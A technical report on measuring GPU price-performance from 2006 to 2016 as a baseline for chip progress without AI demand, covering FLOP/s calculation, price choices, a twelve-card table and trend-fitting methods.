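# GPU price-performance from 2006 to 2016 as a baseline for chip progress without AI

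## What the baseline is meant to tell us

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs the same arithmetic on many data items at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, and from about 2006 to 2016 most buyers were gamers and scientific laboratories. Over those years the chips became steadily cheaper per unit of arithmetic. The usual measure is price-performance, which is the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) a card can perform per second (FLOP/s), divided by its purchase price in dollars.

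*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPUs have since become the standard hardware for training and running AI models. NVIDIA, the largest maker, has added circuits to its GPUs for that work. The baseline is meant to estimate how fast computing per dollar would improve if nobody designed chips for AI or bought chips on the scale that AI companies do. This estimate would be useful if governments or companies ever halted the training of the largest and most capable models, known as frontier training. Anyone planning for such a halt will want to know how much more computing a fixed budget buys five or ten years into it.

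The baseline is a counterfactual estimate of how quickly GPU price-performance would improve without AI. Nobody can observe today's GPU market without AI, so the nearest substitute is the rate of improvement from 2006 to 2016, the last years in which AI was a small part of that market. Only the growth rate comes from that period. Growth would start from the chips on sale at the time of a halt, because a halt would not remove existing chips or the knowledge of how to build them.

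Most ready-made charts measure something else. For instance, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses suitable units (peak FLOP/s in 32-bit precision per inflation-adjusted dollar), but it includes only GPUs that were used to train major AI models or designed for machine learning. It therefore leaves out most gaming cards.

### AI-specific design and AI-scale orders

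"Without AI" removes two things, and a chip can have either one without the other.

The GTX Titan X, a gaming card, had no hardware for the 16-bit arithmetic that suits neural networks, but it still sold heavily to people who wanted it for computation. AnandTech's *FP16 Throughput on GP104* describes two vendors at NVIDIA's 2016 conference asking where they could find more Titan X cards for their compute products. It is unclear how many of those cards were used to train neural networks, but a chip evidently did not need special circuits to attract large orders from outside gaming. Chips designed for AI also sold outside the AI industry. Oak Ridge National Laboratory filled Summit, a supercomputer for scientific research, with V100s, which are datacenter GPUs from 2017 with circuits built for deep learning.

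AI-specific design is the easier of the two to remove, because a series that counts only ordinary 32-bit performance leaves out nearly all of it. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) compares the V100 with its predecessor, the P100. Peak performance rose from 10 to 15 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a factor of 1.5, and from 10 to 120 trillion FLOP/s for training neural networks, a factor of 12.

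No choice of units can remove the effect of AI orders on the price-performance of a GPU's ordinary circuits. Those orders affect the price of scarce cards, the maker's research budget, and chip factories' willingness to pay for the next generation of equipment. Even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain, since AI demand can raise today's prices while funding later improvements. The baseline needs a historical period because the only way to avoid this effect is to use years when AI orders were small.

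### From transistors to FLOP/s

Before 2006 a typical GPU had vertex processors, which worked out where the corners of each triangle in a scene fell on the screen, and separate pixel processors, which worked out the colours inside. Pixel processors outnumbered vertex processors by about three to one, according to Lindholm, Nickolls, Oberman and colleagues (2008), in *NVIDIA Tesla*, and one kind often sat idle while the other was overloaded. NVIDIA (2006), in its technical brief for the GeForce 8800, gave the example of an imaginary chip with 4 vertex units and 8 pixel units. Its speed is limited by the 4 vertex units in a scene heavy in vertices, and by the 8 pixel units in a scene heavy in pixels. If all 12 units were interchangeable, 11 could work on whichever job was the bottleneck.

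The GeForce 8800, released in November 2006, had 128 small, interchangeable cores in 16 groups of eight. Each group issued one instruction at a time to a batch of 32 threads (a thread is one run of a small program, say for one pixel). Sharing the control circuitry leaves more of the chip for arithmetic. But when threads in a batch take different branches of a program, the group has to run the branches one after another, and some cores wait.

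Each core performs a multiply and an add in every clock cycle, computing a × b + c as one step. By convention that step counts as two operations. Hence:

**peak FLOP/s = number of cores × 2 × clock speed**

The GeForce GTX 1080, a gaming card from May 2016, is a convenient example. In *GeForce GTX 1080 Now Available. Learn More In This Deep Dive*, Burnes (2016) lists 2,560 cores, a boost clock of 1,733 MHz and a starting price of $599. The card's peak performance is 2,560 × 2 × 1.733 billion, or 8.87 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to 14.8 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

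The formula gives an upper limit on speed because it assumes that every core has a multiply-add ready in every cycle, which is rarely true of real programs. This matters less for measuring a trend, as long as the ratio of real to peak speed stays roughly steady. The formula also has the major advantage of needing only three numbers from a specification sheet.

Even so, two careful people can get different answers from it.

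Performance figures for the same card can differ because sources use different clock speeds. HEXUS's *Improvements Throughout* lists the GTX 1080 at 8,873 billion FLOP/s, 8 percent more than the 8,228 billion in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Pascal Review*, which used the base clock of 1,607 MHz. NVIDIA introduced boost clocks, which let a chip run faster while it stays cool enough, with its Kepler generation in 2012. A series that uses boost clocks wherever they exist therefore contains a small one-off step in that year. Mixing base and boost clocks among recent cards would be worse. Older cards can also be misread, because the speed labeled "core clock" may not be the one the formula needs. According to NVIDIA, the GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 runs its arithmetic cores at 1.35 GHz and the rest of the chip at 575 MHz. The "core clock" is the slower speed, but the formula needs the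 faster one.

The other is the factor of 2, where the discrepancy is much bigger. NVIDIA credited the GeForce 8800 GTX, with 128 cores at 1.35 GHz, with roughly 520 billion FLOP/s. The formula gives 345.6 billion, because NVIDIA counted three operations per cycle, a multiply-add plus a further multiply. According to TechPowerUp, a database of graphics cards, the further multiply comes from separate units on the chip that mainly compute functions such as sines and logarithms. NVIDIA staff published both figures for the slightly faster 8800 Ultra. Lindholm and colleagues reported 576 billion FLOP/s, whereas a slide from NVIDIA (2006) gives 128 × 2 × 1.5 = 384 billion. Each card from the start of the period needs to be checked for this. The multiply-add count is the one to keep because later cards use it.

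### Number formats, nodes, dies and tensor cores

**Number formats.** A chip can store a number in 64, 32 or 16 bits, formats known as FP64, FP32 and FP16. Using fewer bits makes numbers less exact, but it takes less memory and a smaller circuit for each operation, so halving the number of bits usually about doubles a chip's peak speed. Games mainly use FP32, while many scientific simulations need FP64. Neural networks tolerate small errors unusually well, and NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) gives this as the reason each 32-bit core of the P100 can perform two FP16 operations at once. The GTX 1080, from the same generation, runs FP16 at only 1/64 of its FP32 rate. In this report, FLOP/s means theoretical peak FP32 speed unless labeled otherwise.

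A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a nominal length in nanometres. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area. NVIDIA's 28 nm M40 has 8 billion transistors on 601 mm² of silicon, while its 16 nm P100 has 15.3 billion on 610 mm².

A die is the piece of silicon that carries one chip. Factories process silicon in wafers of fixed size, so a bigger die means fewer chips per wafer, and a larger share of those chips will contain a defect. Die area therefore has a large effect on the cost of making a chip. The GTX 1080's die measures 314 mm², about half the size of the previous year's GTX 980 Ti die, and the card's peak performance is 46 percent higher.

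A tensor core multiplies small matrices in one instruction, and training a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplication. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*, the first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices of FP16 numbers and added a third, performing 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations, per clock cycle. The peak formula still works with 128 in place of 2. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and 5,120 ordinary ones, so its tensor cores can perform 81,920 operations per cycle, eight times the ordinary cores' 10,240. NVIDIA gave the resulting peak as up to 125 trillion FLOP/s and described the increase in chip area and power as "only modest".

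The twelvefold jump from P100 to V100 is the product of three factors. Ordinary progress accounts for a factor of 1.5, and moving to FP16, which the P100 could already do, accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 4 comes from the matrix circuit itself.

### Why 2006 to 2016

The 2006 start date reflects changes in both hardware and software. The GeForce 8800 introduced programmable, unified cores in November 2006, and in 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, its system for writing general programs for GPUs in the C language. Chemists, for example, could then buy a graphics card and use its FLOP/s for their own work. ACM Queue lists computational chemistry, sorting and physics models among the early uses.

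Earlier cards do not fit on the same scale. NVIDIA's GeForce 256 of 1999, the first product it called a GPU, processed vertices in 32-bit floating point and pixels in integers, and the Radeon 9700 of 2002 used 24-bit numbers for pixels. Adding up the output of such units mixes number formats, and buyers could use that arithmetic for little besides graphics. The data are also poor. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in computing and AI, dropped everything before 2006 from its set of GPU prices and speeds. It listed fifteen of the excluded chips, and fourteen had no FLOP/s figure. The exception was the graphics chip of the Xbox 360 games console, which was also an early unified design. A trend line that runs back to 2000 probably reflects the change in what GPUs were as much as any change in their cost.

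NVIDIA added FP16 hardware to its datacenter GPUs in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. Of the GPUs released in 2016, the P100 has FP16 hardware meant for deep learning, while the GTX 1080 has almost none and can stay in the sample. These dates mark only when features for deep learning entered chip designs. Some researchers were training neural networks on ordinary gaming cards well before 2016.

Extending an FP32 baseline past 2016 also requires separating FP32 from TF32, a format that NVIDIA's tensor cores have accepted since 2020. TF32 keeps the range of a 32-bit number but drops much of its precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues make no distinction between the two, which is reasonable for tracking the best performance on offer. In a baseline without AI, however, combining them would include tensor-core performance that an FP32 series otherwise leaves out.

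### Converting growth rates

If price-performance grows by a fraction *g* each year, it multiplies by (1 + *g*)^*t* over *t* years. The two other common ways of stating the same rate are:

- doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)
- tenfold time = ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*)

| Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.0 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
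| 20% | 3.8 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| 26% | 3.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 33% | 2.4 | 8.1 | 17.3 |
| 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 | 53.9 |

Most published estimates for GPUs fall between the first row and the last. Small differences in the annual rate become large over a decade. At 26 percent a year, computing per dollar grows tenfold in ten years, while at 33 percent it grows seventeenfold.

Authors also report growth in units that are easy to misread. Epoch AI uses orders of magnitude per year, where *x* orders of magnitude correspond to *g* = 10^*x* − 1, so 0.122 means 32 percent growth. Statistical fits usually produce a continuous rate β, from the model *Y* = α*e*^(β*t*), for which *g* = *e*^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. A β of 0.285 means growth of 33 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.4 years. Misreading it as 28.5 percent annual growth gives a doubling time of 2.8 years. The common shortcut of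 dividing 70 by the percentage is also inaccurate at these rates. For 49 percent growth, it gives a doubling time of 1.4 years, but the correct figure is 1.7.

The annual growth rate *g* between two cards released *t* years apart is the ratio of their figures raised to the power 1/*t*, minus 1. The 8800 GTX and the GTX 1080 are about nine and a half years apart. Counting only multiply-adds for both cards, peak FLOP/s per card rose by a factor of 25.7, or roughly 40 percent a year. NVIDIA's figure for the 8800 GTX is larger because it includes one extra multiply, and using it reduces the factor to 17 and the rate to roughly 35 percent. Over another ten years, the first rate would multiply performance by 30 and the second by a little under 20.

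## Choose the measure of performance and the price

Each card has a recommended price at launch, different retail prices over the following years, and negotiated prices for companies that order thousands. The choice of price and the choice of speed measure can each change the estimated growth rate by several percentage points. A table small enough to check by hand shows both effects.

### Twelve cards

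The twelve gaming cards below are GeForce cards from NVIDIA and Radeon cards from AMD, its main competitor. The speeds are FP32 peaks that count only multiply-adds and use the boost clock where a card has one. Where two clocks appear, the base clock comes first. The prices are the makers' recommended US launch prices, not adjusted for inflation.

| Card | Launch | Price ($) | Peak FP32 (billion FLOP/s) | Transistors (millions) | Die (mm²) | Node (nm) | Clock (MHz) | Power (W) | Billion FLOP/s per $ |
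|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | Nov 2006 | 599 | 346 | 681 | 484 | 90 | 1,350 | 155 | 0.58 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | Jun 2008 | 649 | 622 | 1,400 | 576 | 65 | 1,296 | 236 | 0.96 |
| Radeon HD 4850 | Jun 2008 | 199 | 1,000 | 956 | 256 | 55 | 625 | 110 | 5.03 |
| Radeon HD 5870 | Sep 2009 | 379 | 2,720 | 2,154 | 334 | 40 | 850 | 188 | 7.18 |
| GeForce GTX 580 | Nov 2010 | 499 | 1,581 | 3,000 | 520 | 40 | 1,544 | 244 | 3.17 |
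| Radeon HD 7970 | Dec 2011 | 550 | 3,789 | 4,313 | 352 | 28 | 925 | 250 | 6.89 |
| GeForce GTX 680 | Mar 2012 | 499 | 3,250 | 3,540 | 294 | 28 | 1,006 / 1,058 | 195 | 6.51 |
| Radeon R9 290 | Nov 2013 | 399 | 4,849 | 6,200 | 438 | 28 | 947 | 250 | 12.15 |
| GeForce GTX 970 | Sep 2014 | 329 | 3,920 | 5,200 | 398 | 28 | 1,050 / 1,178 | 148 | 11.92 |
| GeForce GTX 980 Ti | Jun 2015 | 649 | 6,060 | 8,000 | 601 | 28 | 1,000 / 1,076 | 250 | 9.34 |
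| GeForce GTX 1080 | May 2016 | 599 | 8,873 | 7,200 | 314 | 16 | 1,607 / 1,733 | 180 | 14.81 |
| Radeon RX 480 (4 GB) | Jun 2016 | 199 | 5,834 | 5,700 | 232 | 14 | 1,120 / 1,266 | 150 | 29.32 |

AMD announced the HD 7970 in December 2011, and shops began selling it in January 2012, so other tables may put it in either year.

Anyone who extends the table should recompute each speed from the core count and the clock, because public lists contain copying errors. One widely used list shows 1,505 billion FLOP/s for the GeForce GTX 660, which is the figure for a smaller card, the GTX 650 Ti Boost. The GTX 660's 960 cores at 980 MHz give 1,882 billion. Prices can't be calculated from specifications, so each one needs a second source, such as a launch review. Published prices for the GeForce 8800 GT of 2007 range from about $300 to $349.

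### Two pairs of cards, two doubling times

The 8800 GTX and the GTX 1080 were each NVIDIA's top gaming card at launch, and both cost $599. The price therefore cancels out, and FLOP/s per dollar grew by the same 40 percent a year as FLOP/s per card, a factor of 25.7 over 9.55 years:

doubling time = 9.55 × ln 2 / ln 25.7 = 2.0 years

The HD 4850 and the RX 480 each offered more FLOP/s per dollar than any earlier card in the table. Both cost $199. Performance rose by a factor of 5.83 in 8.01 years, which gives a doubling time of 3.1 years and growth of 25 percent a year. Over a decade, this rate multiplies computing per dollar by 9, less than a third of the factor for the NVIDIA pair.

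The next table repeats both calculations with one choice changed at a time.

| Choice | 8800 GTX to GTX 1080 | HD 4850 to RX 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: boost clock, multiply-adds only, launch price | 2.0 years (40%) | 3.1 years (25%) |
| Base clock instead of boost | 2.1 years (39%) | 3.4 years (23%) |
| Extra multiply counted for the 8800 GTX | 2.3 years (35%) | no change |
| Inflation removed | 1.9 years (43%) | 3.0 years (26%) |
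| Dearer version of the 2016 card | 2.1 years (38%) | 3.5 years (22%) |
| Electricity for three years of constant use added | 2.1 years (39%) | 3.6 years (21%) |

Either the base clock or the boost clock is defensible if every card gets the same treatment. The maker guarantees the base clock, but the boost clock is closer to the speed at which a well-cooled card runs. The choice matters more for the second pair because the RX 480 gains 13 percent from its boost clock and the HD 4850 has none. If two cards with the same chip differ by about a tenth for no visible reason, that is a sign that the table mixes base and boost clocks.

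No other choice in the table changes the NVIDIA result more than whether to count the extra multiply. The usual sign that it was counted by mistake is a speed exactly 1.5 times what the formula gives. The GTX 280 also needs this check, since NVIDIA advertised it at 933 billion FLOP/s, 1.5 times the formula's 622 billion.

**Inflation.** US consumer prices rose by about 19 percent between the launches of the first pair and about 10 percent between those of the second. The GTX 1080's $599 was therefore worth about $503 in 2006 dollars. Adjusting for inflation makes sense when projecting what a budget of constant purchasing power will buy, and it allows comparison with studies that do the same. When prices are rising, the adjustment always increases the measured growth rate, so a lower rate means that it was applied backwards.

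**Version.** NVIDIA sold its own edition of the GTX 1080 for $699, and AMD sold an RX 480 with 8 GB of memory for $239. Both cards also came in cheaper versions, which are the better match for the older cards. A data set that uses whichever price a reviewer mentioned will mix cheaper and more expensive versions.

None of these choices eliminates the gap between doubling times of two and three years, but the start date explains part of it. AMD's HD 3850 went on sale seven months before the HD 4850, at $179, with 2.4 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Measured from that card to the RX 480, the doubling time is 2.4 years. The HD 4770 came out ten months after the HD 4850, at $109, with 8.8 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Starting with that card instead gives 4.1 years. The result varies this much across start dates less than a year and a half apart because progress came in steps. AMD's top card in December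 2011, the HD 7970, had slightly less performance per dollar than its top card of September 2009. Regressions on large samples of cards reduce this dependence on endpoints.

Another part of the gap comes from comparing cards from different makers. Among NVIDIA cards, the GTX 280 and GTX 1080 give a doubling time of 2.0 years from 2008 to 2016. Two cheap NVIDIA cards, the $159 GeForce 9800 GT of 2008 and the $199 GTX 1060 of 2016, give 2.5 years. AMD's pair gives 3.1 years. So choosing cheap cards accounts for about half a year of the difference, and choosing AMD cards accounts for somewhat more.

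Peak figures probably overstate the performance of AMD's early chips. The HD 4850's 800 cores work in groups of five, and to keep a whole group busy, the compiler (the software that translates a program for the chip) has to find five independent operations in every cycle, which it often can't. AMD dropped this design with the HD 7970, so the later cards come closer to their peaks. A peak-based series that begins with the HD 4850 therefore starts too high and understates the growth in usable performance. The best-value cards are still the right ones to follow for a buyer who wants the most computing from a fixed budget, but 3.1 years is more likely too long than too short for their usable performance.

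### FP32 or FP64

Scientific buyers would prefer an FP64 series. One exists for most of the cards, but it grows slowly. The HD 4850 could perform 200 billion FP64 operations per second and the RX 480 could perform 365 billion. Both cost $199, which gives a doubling time of 9.2 years. The HD 7970 could already perform 947 billion in 2011. The 8800 GTX had no FP64 hardware, so the series cannot start in 2006.

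AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, also found in 2017 that FP64 performance per dollar had not improved in five years and had become markedly worse. The group guessed that manufacturers were sacrificing FP64 speed for FP32 speed, and it left FP64 out of its estimate of the trend.

FP64 speed depends on chip area and also on which customers the makers let use the FP64 hardware they had already built. NVIDIA's GTX Titan and GTX 780, both from 2013, use the same chip of 7.08 billion transistors, but the Titan runs FP64 at one third of its FP32 rate and the GTX 780 at one twenty-fourth. A Titan buyer paid 54 percent more ($999 against $649) and got nine times the FP64 speed. A trend in FP64 speed per dollar across gaming cards mostly reflects such decisions.

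FP32 is the better choice for the baseline because every card since 2006 supports it and games depend on it, so makers had no reason to limit it. An FP64 figure entered by mistake in an FP32 column is easy to spot because it is lower than the neighbouring cards' figures by a whole-number factor, typically 8, 16, 24 or 32.

### Peak speed, benchmark score or frame rate

Peak speeds are available for every card, but they can rank cards wrongly. The peak speed of NVIDIA's GeForce 8800 GTS 512, released in December 2007, is 20 percent higher than the 8800 GTX's, yet in some games it only matched the older card. Its memory connection is 256 bits wide, compared with 384 for the 8800 GTX, and its cores had to wait for data more often.

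A benchmark is a standard program that measures how fast a machine completes a task. Its advantage is that it counts only work that gets done. AI Impacts used archived web pages from PassMark, a company that collects benchmark results and prices, to track the most cost-effective GPUs over several years. It took the 95th percentile of the top 50 cards instead of the best one because the top entries appeared and vanished too erratically to be real offers. Benchmark score per dollar doubled every 3.7 years up to early 2017. Peak FP32 speed per dollar, at launch prices, rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubled every 3.0 to 4.8 years.

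The group read this as agreement between the two measures and assumed that real speed stays at a roughly constant fraction of the peak. But the comparison changes both the performance measure and the price, because the PassMark series uses current shop prices. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), a later study by the group, allows a fairer test because it combined peak speeds with PassMark's shop prices. For 2011 to 2016, it found improvement at a rate of tenfold in about 16 years, or a doubling time of 4.8 years. The benchmark score per dollar grew faster than the peak per dollar, over largely overlapping years and with prices from the same company. Different selections of cards could explain some of the difference. It would also arise if newer cards, particularly AMD's, used more of their peak speed.

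A common problem with benchmarks is that their publishers revise them. AI Impacts found fivefold disparities between versions of Geekbench, another popular test, and saw high scores in PassMark's processor data drop away at one point, probably after a change to the test. Such a revision shows up as a jump or fall in the scores of many unrelated products on the same date. Some sources also listed "FLOPS" without stating whether the number was measured or calculated from a specification sheet.

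Most buyers between 2006 and 2016 were paying for frame rate, the number of images a card draws per second in a game, but frame rate is hard to turn into a long series. An 8800 GTX cannot run many games from 2016, and a GTX 1080 running a game from 2006 spends much of its time waiting for the computer's main processor. When something other than the GPU limits a test, cards with very different prices show nearly the same frame rate. A ten-year series therefore has to link several sets of reviews through cards that appear in more than one set, and every link adds error.

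Peak FP32 performance is the most practical measure for the baseline. Benchmark scores can be used to check whether cards have moved closer to their peak performance. Memory bandwidth per dollar is a further check, especially for AI workloads that spend much of their time moving data.

AI Impacts warns that its researchers kept getting unbelievable results and then searching for the mistakes behind them. Whichever measure is used, this process tends to miss errors that produce plausible results. It is better to check every row in the same way, including those that fit the trend.

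### Launch price or street price

A launch price is easy to verify because it is a single public number with a date, but it may reflect the market only briefly. NVIDIA launched the GTX 260 at $449 on June 16, 2008. AMD released the HD 4850 at $199 nine days later. By September, NVIDIA was selling an improved GTX 260, with 216 cores instead of 192, for $299, so the card's FLOP/s per dollar had risen by 69 percent in three months.

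The prices of existing cards also fell after launch. The 8800 GTX dropped from about $600 to under $400 before NVIDIA discontinued it, and the 8800 Ultra dropped from $829 to as little as $200. A launch-price series misses these cuts unless the manufacturer re-releases the old chip under a new name. In 2013, AMD put the HD 7970's chip into the R9 280X, with slightly higher clock speeds, and charged $299. The same chip therefore appears twice in a launch-price series, with its FLOP/s per dollar doubling in under two years.

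Street prices reflect what people paid, including for older cards, but they do not necessarily produce a faster trend than launch prices. The growth rate differs only if the discount from launch prices changes over time. If shops always sold the best-value card at 20 percent below the best launch price, the street series would be higher throughout but would grow at the same rate.

AI Impacts found that GPU price-performance improved more slowly when measured by street prices than by launch prices. Its launch-price series tracks the cheapest FP32 performance at each date from November 2007 to January 2020, in 2019 dollars. The cost per FLOP/s fell by about 17 percent a year, or tenfold in 12.5 years. For street prices, AI Impacts used 38,138 PassMark price records covering 352 GPUs. It removed the cheapest 5 percent of the data in each short interval, to exclude odd offers and tiny batches,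 and fitted a trend to the cheapest remaining cards. From 2011 to early 2020, the cost fell by about 13 percent a year, or tenfold in 17 years (95 percent confidence interval 16.3 to 18.1 years).

These figures are falls in cost, so they need converting before they can be compared with growth in FLOP/s per dollar. If cost falls 17 percent a year, a dollar buys 1 / (1 − 0.17) = 1.20 times as much each year, which is growth of 20 percent. A fall of 13 percent corresponds to growth of 15 percent.

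Some of the difference comes from the years covered. When AI Impacts restricted its launch prices to 2011–2019, the time for a tenfold improvement rose from 12.5 years to 13.5. Much of the rest probably comes from the starting prices. At the beginning of 2011, the best street price was already somewhat lower than the best launch price, so the street series had less room to improve.

Cryptocurrency miners bought so many GPUs in 2017 that street prices rose, but this explains little of the slower trend. If the street-price series ends in December 2016, before the rise, the time for a tenfold improvement falls only from 17 years to about 16.

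AI Impacts prefers its street-price estimate, which it considers closer to what buyers actually paid. But the street-price data begin in 2011, so they miss the first half of the 2006 to 2016 period. They also come from a single company that seems to take its prices from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and they do not record how many cards were available at each price or what a bulk buyer would have paid. A second data set of 319,147 price records contained clearly wrong prices, and the group used it only as a cross-check. Launch prices are the better main series for this baseline, but the street-price estimate is a reason to take slower growth seriously.

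Launch prices and street prices distort price-performance in different ways. A launch price that buyers never accepted makes one card look much worse than others of its generation. Errors in street price data cause spikes in performance per dollar that disappear within days, and a shortage raises the street price of nearly every card at once.

### Gaming cards, datacenter cards and whole systems

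Gaming cards suit the baseline because gamers made up most of the market and makers published prices for the cards. Datacenter cards are closer to what AI companies buy today, but their makers often publish no recommended price, and large customers negotiate undisclosed discounts. Datacenter prices also cover things that FLOP/s don't measure, such as larger memories, error correction and support contracts. A series that switches from gaming to datacenter cards will therefore show a sudden drop in FLOP/s per dollar, even if neither market changed.

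Prices for whole systems differ even more. In 2017, AI Impacts estimated that leading supercomputers cost around $3 per billion FLOP/s, while its later study found that gaming GPUs cost $0.03 at launch that year. The hundredfold gap comes mainly from the networking, storage and cooling included in a supercomputer's price, and from the use of measured FP64 speed in supercomputer rankings, rather than from the chips.

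Rental prices include the cloud provider's other costs and profit margin. AI Impacts tracked one type of cloud server that cost $1.17 an hour in April 2015 and $0.62 in October 2017 on a three-year contract. That drop may reflect competition between cloud providers as much as cheaper hardware, so rental prices are a poor guide to chip progress.

### Purchase price alone or with electricity

A gamer can ignore the cost of electricity. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, playing on a GTX 1080 for two hours a day uses about $47 of electricity over three years. A laboratory that runs the card continuously for the same period pays about $568, nearly the price of the card.

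For the second case, each card's cost is its launch price plus its power in kilowatts × 26,280 hours × $0.12. The 8800 GTX then costs $1,088 and the GTX 1080 costs $1,167. Including electricity raises this pair's doubling time only from 2.04 to 2.09 years. It raises the cheap pair's doubling time more, from 3.1 to 3.6 years, because electricity makes up more of the total cost of the HD 4850 ($546) and the RX 480 ($672). Both doubling times rise because FLOP/s per watt grew more slowly than FLOP/s per dollar.

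It is reasonable to include electricity in a projection about datacenters if the author states the price of power, the hours of use and the card's lifetime. The rated power in the table is a maximum, so applying it to a card that sits idle most of the day exaggerates the cost. If adding electricity to a series of expensive cards sharply changes the growth rate, the cause is usually an error in units, most often watts in place of kilowatts.

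### What Intel's price lists show about posted prices

Intel's desktop processors are a well-documented case of accurate posted prices giving a misleading picture of progress. The official US producer price index for microprocessors fell by 38 percent a year from 2000 to 2009 but by only 4 percent a year from 2010 to 2014, which made it look as if technical progress had collapsed.

The index uses a matched-model method, which follows the price of the same product from one period to the next. This method worked until about 2009, because Intel cut the prices of its existing processors when it released better ones. After that, Intel usually left the old prices unchanged. If Intel sells a processor for $300 and then releases a faster one at the same price, without changing the price of the first, buyers get more for their money, but a matched-model index shows no change.

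The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2018) had a further reason to distrust the lists. They argued that Intel gave selected customers growing discounts as a model aged, so the posted price of an old processor was not what those customers paid. They used only the first four quarterly prices of each model and compared old and new processors with a hedonic regression, a statistical method that estimates how a product's price depends on its features. In its simplest form:

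log(price) = *a* + *d* × (1 in the later year, 0 in the earlier) + *b* × log(performance)

The coefficient *b* measures how much more buyers pay for a faster processor in the same year, and *d* measures how the price of a given level of performance changed between the two years. Fitting the equation to each pair of neighbouring years gives a chain of price changes. With the SPEC speed benchmark as the only feature, the estimated price decline was 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013.

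That figure depends heavily on the choice of feature. The same regression on Intel's public price lists gives a similar fall of 45 percent a year. SPEC speed mainly measures a single core, so three Intel processors with two, four and eight cores score almost the same (73, 71 and 72) but cost $117, $339 and $999. They score 132, 183 and 328 on SPEC rate, which uses all the cores. Using SPEC rate as the feature reduces the estimated price fall to 30 percent a year.

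Adding core count, clock speeds, cache, power and other features, to make nine in total, reduces the estimated price fall to 9 percent. The average across all 512 possible combinations of the nine features is 14 percent, and no combination gives a faster fall than SPEC speed alone. The nine-feature version fits prices better, explaining 96 percent of the variation against 65 percent for SPEC speed alone. But it also implies that, with the other features held constant, buyers pay less for a processor with a higher SPEC speed score, which is hard to believe. The features overlap so much that the regression cannot reliably separate their effects, so the close fit does not establish that 9 percent is right.

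The results of the two single-benchmark regressions differ less than they seem to. The regressions estimate how fast the price of fixed performance falls, but the GPU baseline requires the growth in performance at a fixed price. If price is held constant in the equation, log performance rises by −*d*/*b* each year. For SPEC speed, the average *d* is −0.60 and the average *b* is 2.87, so performance at a given price grew by about 23 percent a year. For SPEC rate, the averages are −0.36 and 1.64, which gives about 24 percent. Inverting the 45 percent annual price fall for SPEC speed would have suggested growth of 82 percent.

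Measuring progress in FLOP/s per dollar is equivalent to using a hedonic regression with *b* set to 1, so that twice the speed is worth twice the price, and with no other features included. Setting *b* to 1 is sensible for buyers who can split their work across many cards, since two cards at $199 do the work of one card with twice the speed. But makers do not set prices this way. A GTX 1080 cost three times as much as an RX 480 and had 1.5 times the peak FLOP/s. A series that drifts from cheap cards towards expensive ones will therefore understate progress, so each pair in the worked example keeps to one price level.

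## Fit the trend and explain why published estimates differ

A regression uses every card in the sample, so one unusual launch affects the result less than it would in a comparison of two cards. Cards near either end of the period still have a lot of influence.

### Regress the logarithm on time

Take the natural logarithm of each card's FLOP/s per dollar and fit a straight line against the launch date *t*, measured in years:

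ln(FLOP/s per dollar) = *a* + *βt*

If *y* stands for the logarithm and a bar for an average, the least-squares slope is

β = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

and annual growth is *e*^β − 1. The logarithm is needed because errors grow with the level. Missing a card by 1 billion FLOP/s per dollar is a small error for the RX 480, at 29 billion, but it is nearly twice the entire value of the 8800 GTX. A curve fitted to the raw values would follow the newest cards and almost ignore the oldest. Giving extra weight to cards with high FLOP/s per dollar brings back the same problem, even after taking logarithms.

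A 95 percent interval for the slope extends about two standard errors either side (2.2 for a dozen cards). The standard error is *s* / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *s* is the typical distance of a card from the line. A spreadsheet's LINEST function returns both the slope and its standard error. For the twelve cards in the launch-price table, β is 0.295 with a standard error of 0.053, so price-performance grew an estimated 34 percent a year and doubled every 2.4 years. The interval runs from 19 to 51 percent a year, or from a doubling time of 3.9 years down to 1.7. The two ends are converted separately because the interval for the doubling time is not symmetric. That interval includes both the two-year and the three-year doubling times from the pairs of cards.

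Some studies instead use a bootstrap: they draw many random samples of cards from the data, with repeats allowed, and refit the line each time. Epoch AI drew 1,000 samples in its 2023 study of machine-learning hardware and reported the 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives a 90 percent interval, which is narrower than a 95 percent interval from the same data would be.

Either kind of interval accounts only for the scatter of the cards around the line. Using different prices, years or cards can move the slope outside that interval.

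### All cards or only the frontier

The price-performance frontier is the card with the most FLOP/s per dollar on sale at each date. A line fitted to all cards can have quite a different slope from one fitted to the frontier. In an invented example, two cards go on sale every four years, one good value and one expensive. The figures are in billions of FLOP/s per dollar.

| Year | Good-value card | Expensive card |
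|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 |

The good-value card always has the best price-performance, which doubles every 4 years, or grows 19 percent a year. The expensive card's price-performance doubles every 2 years because it is catching up. A regression on all six cards gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 30 percent a year, but a buyer who always chose the best-value card would have seen growth of only 19 percent a year.

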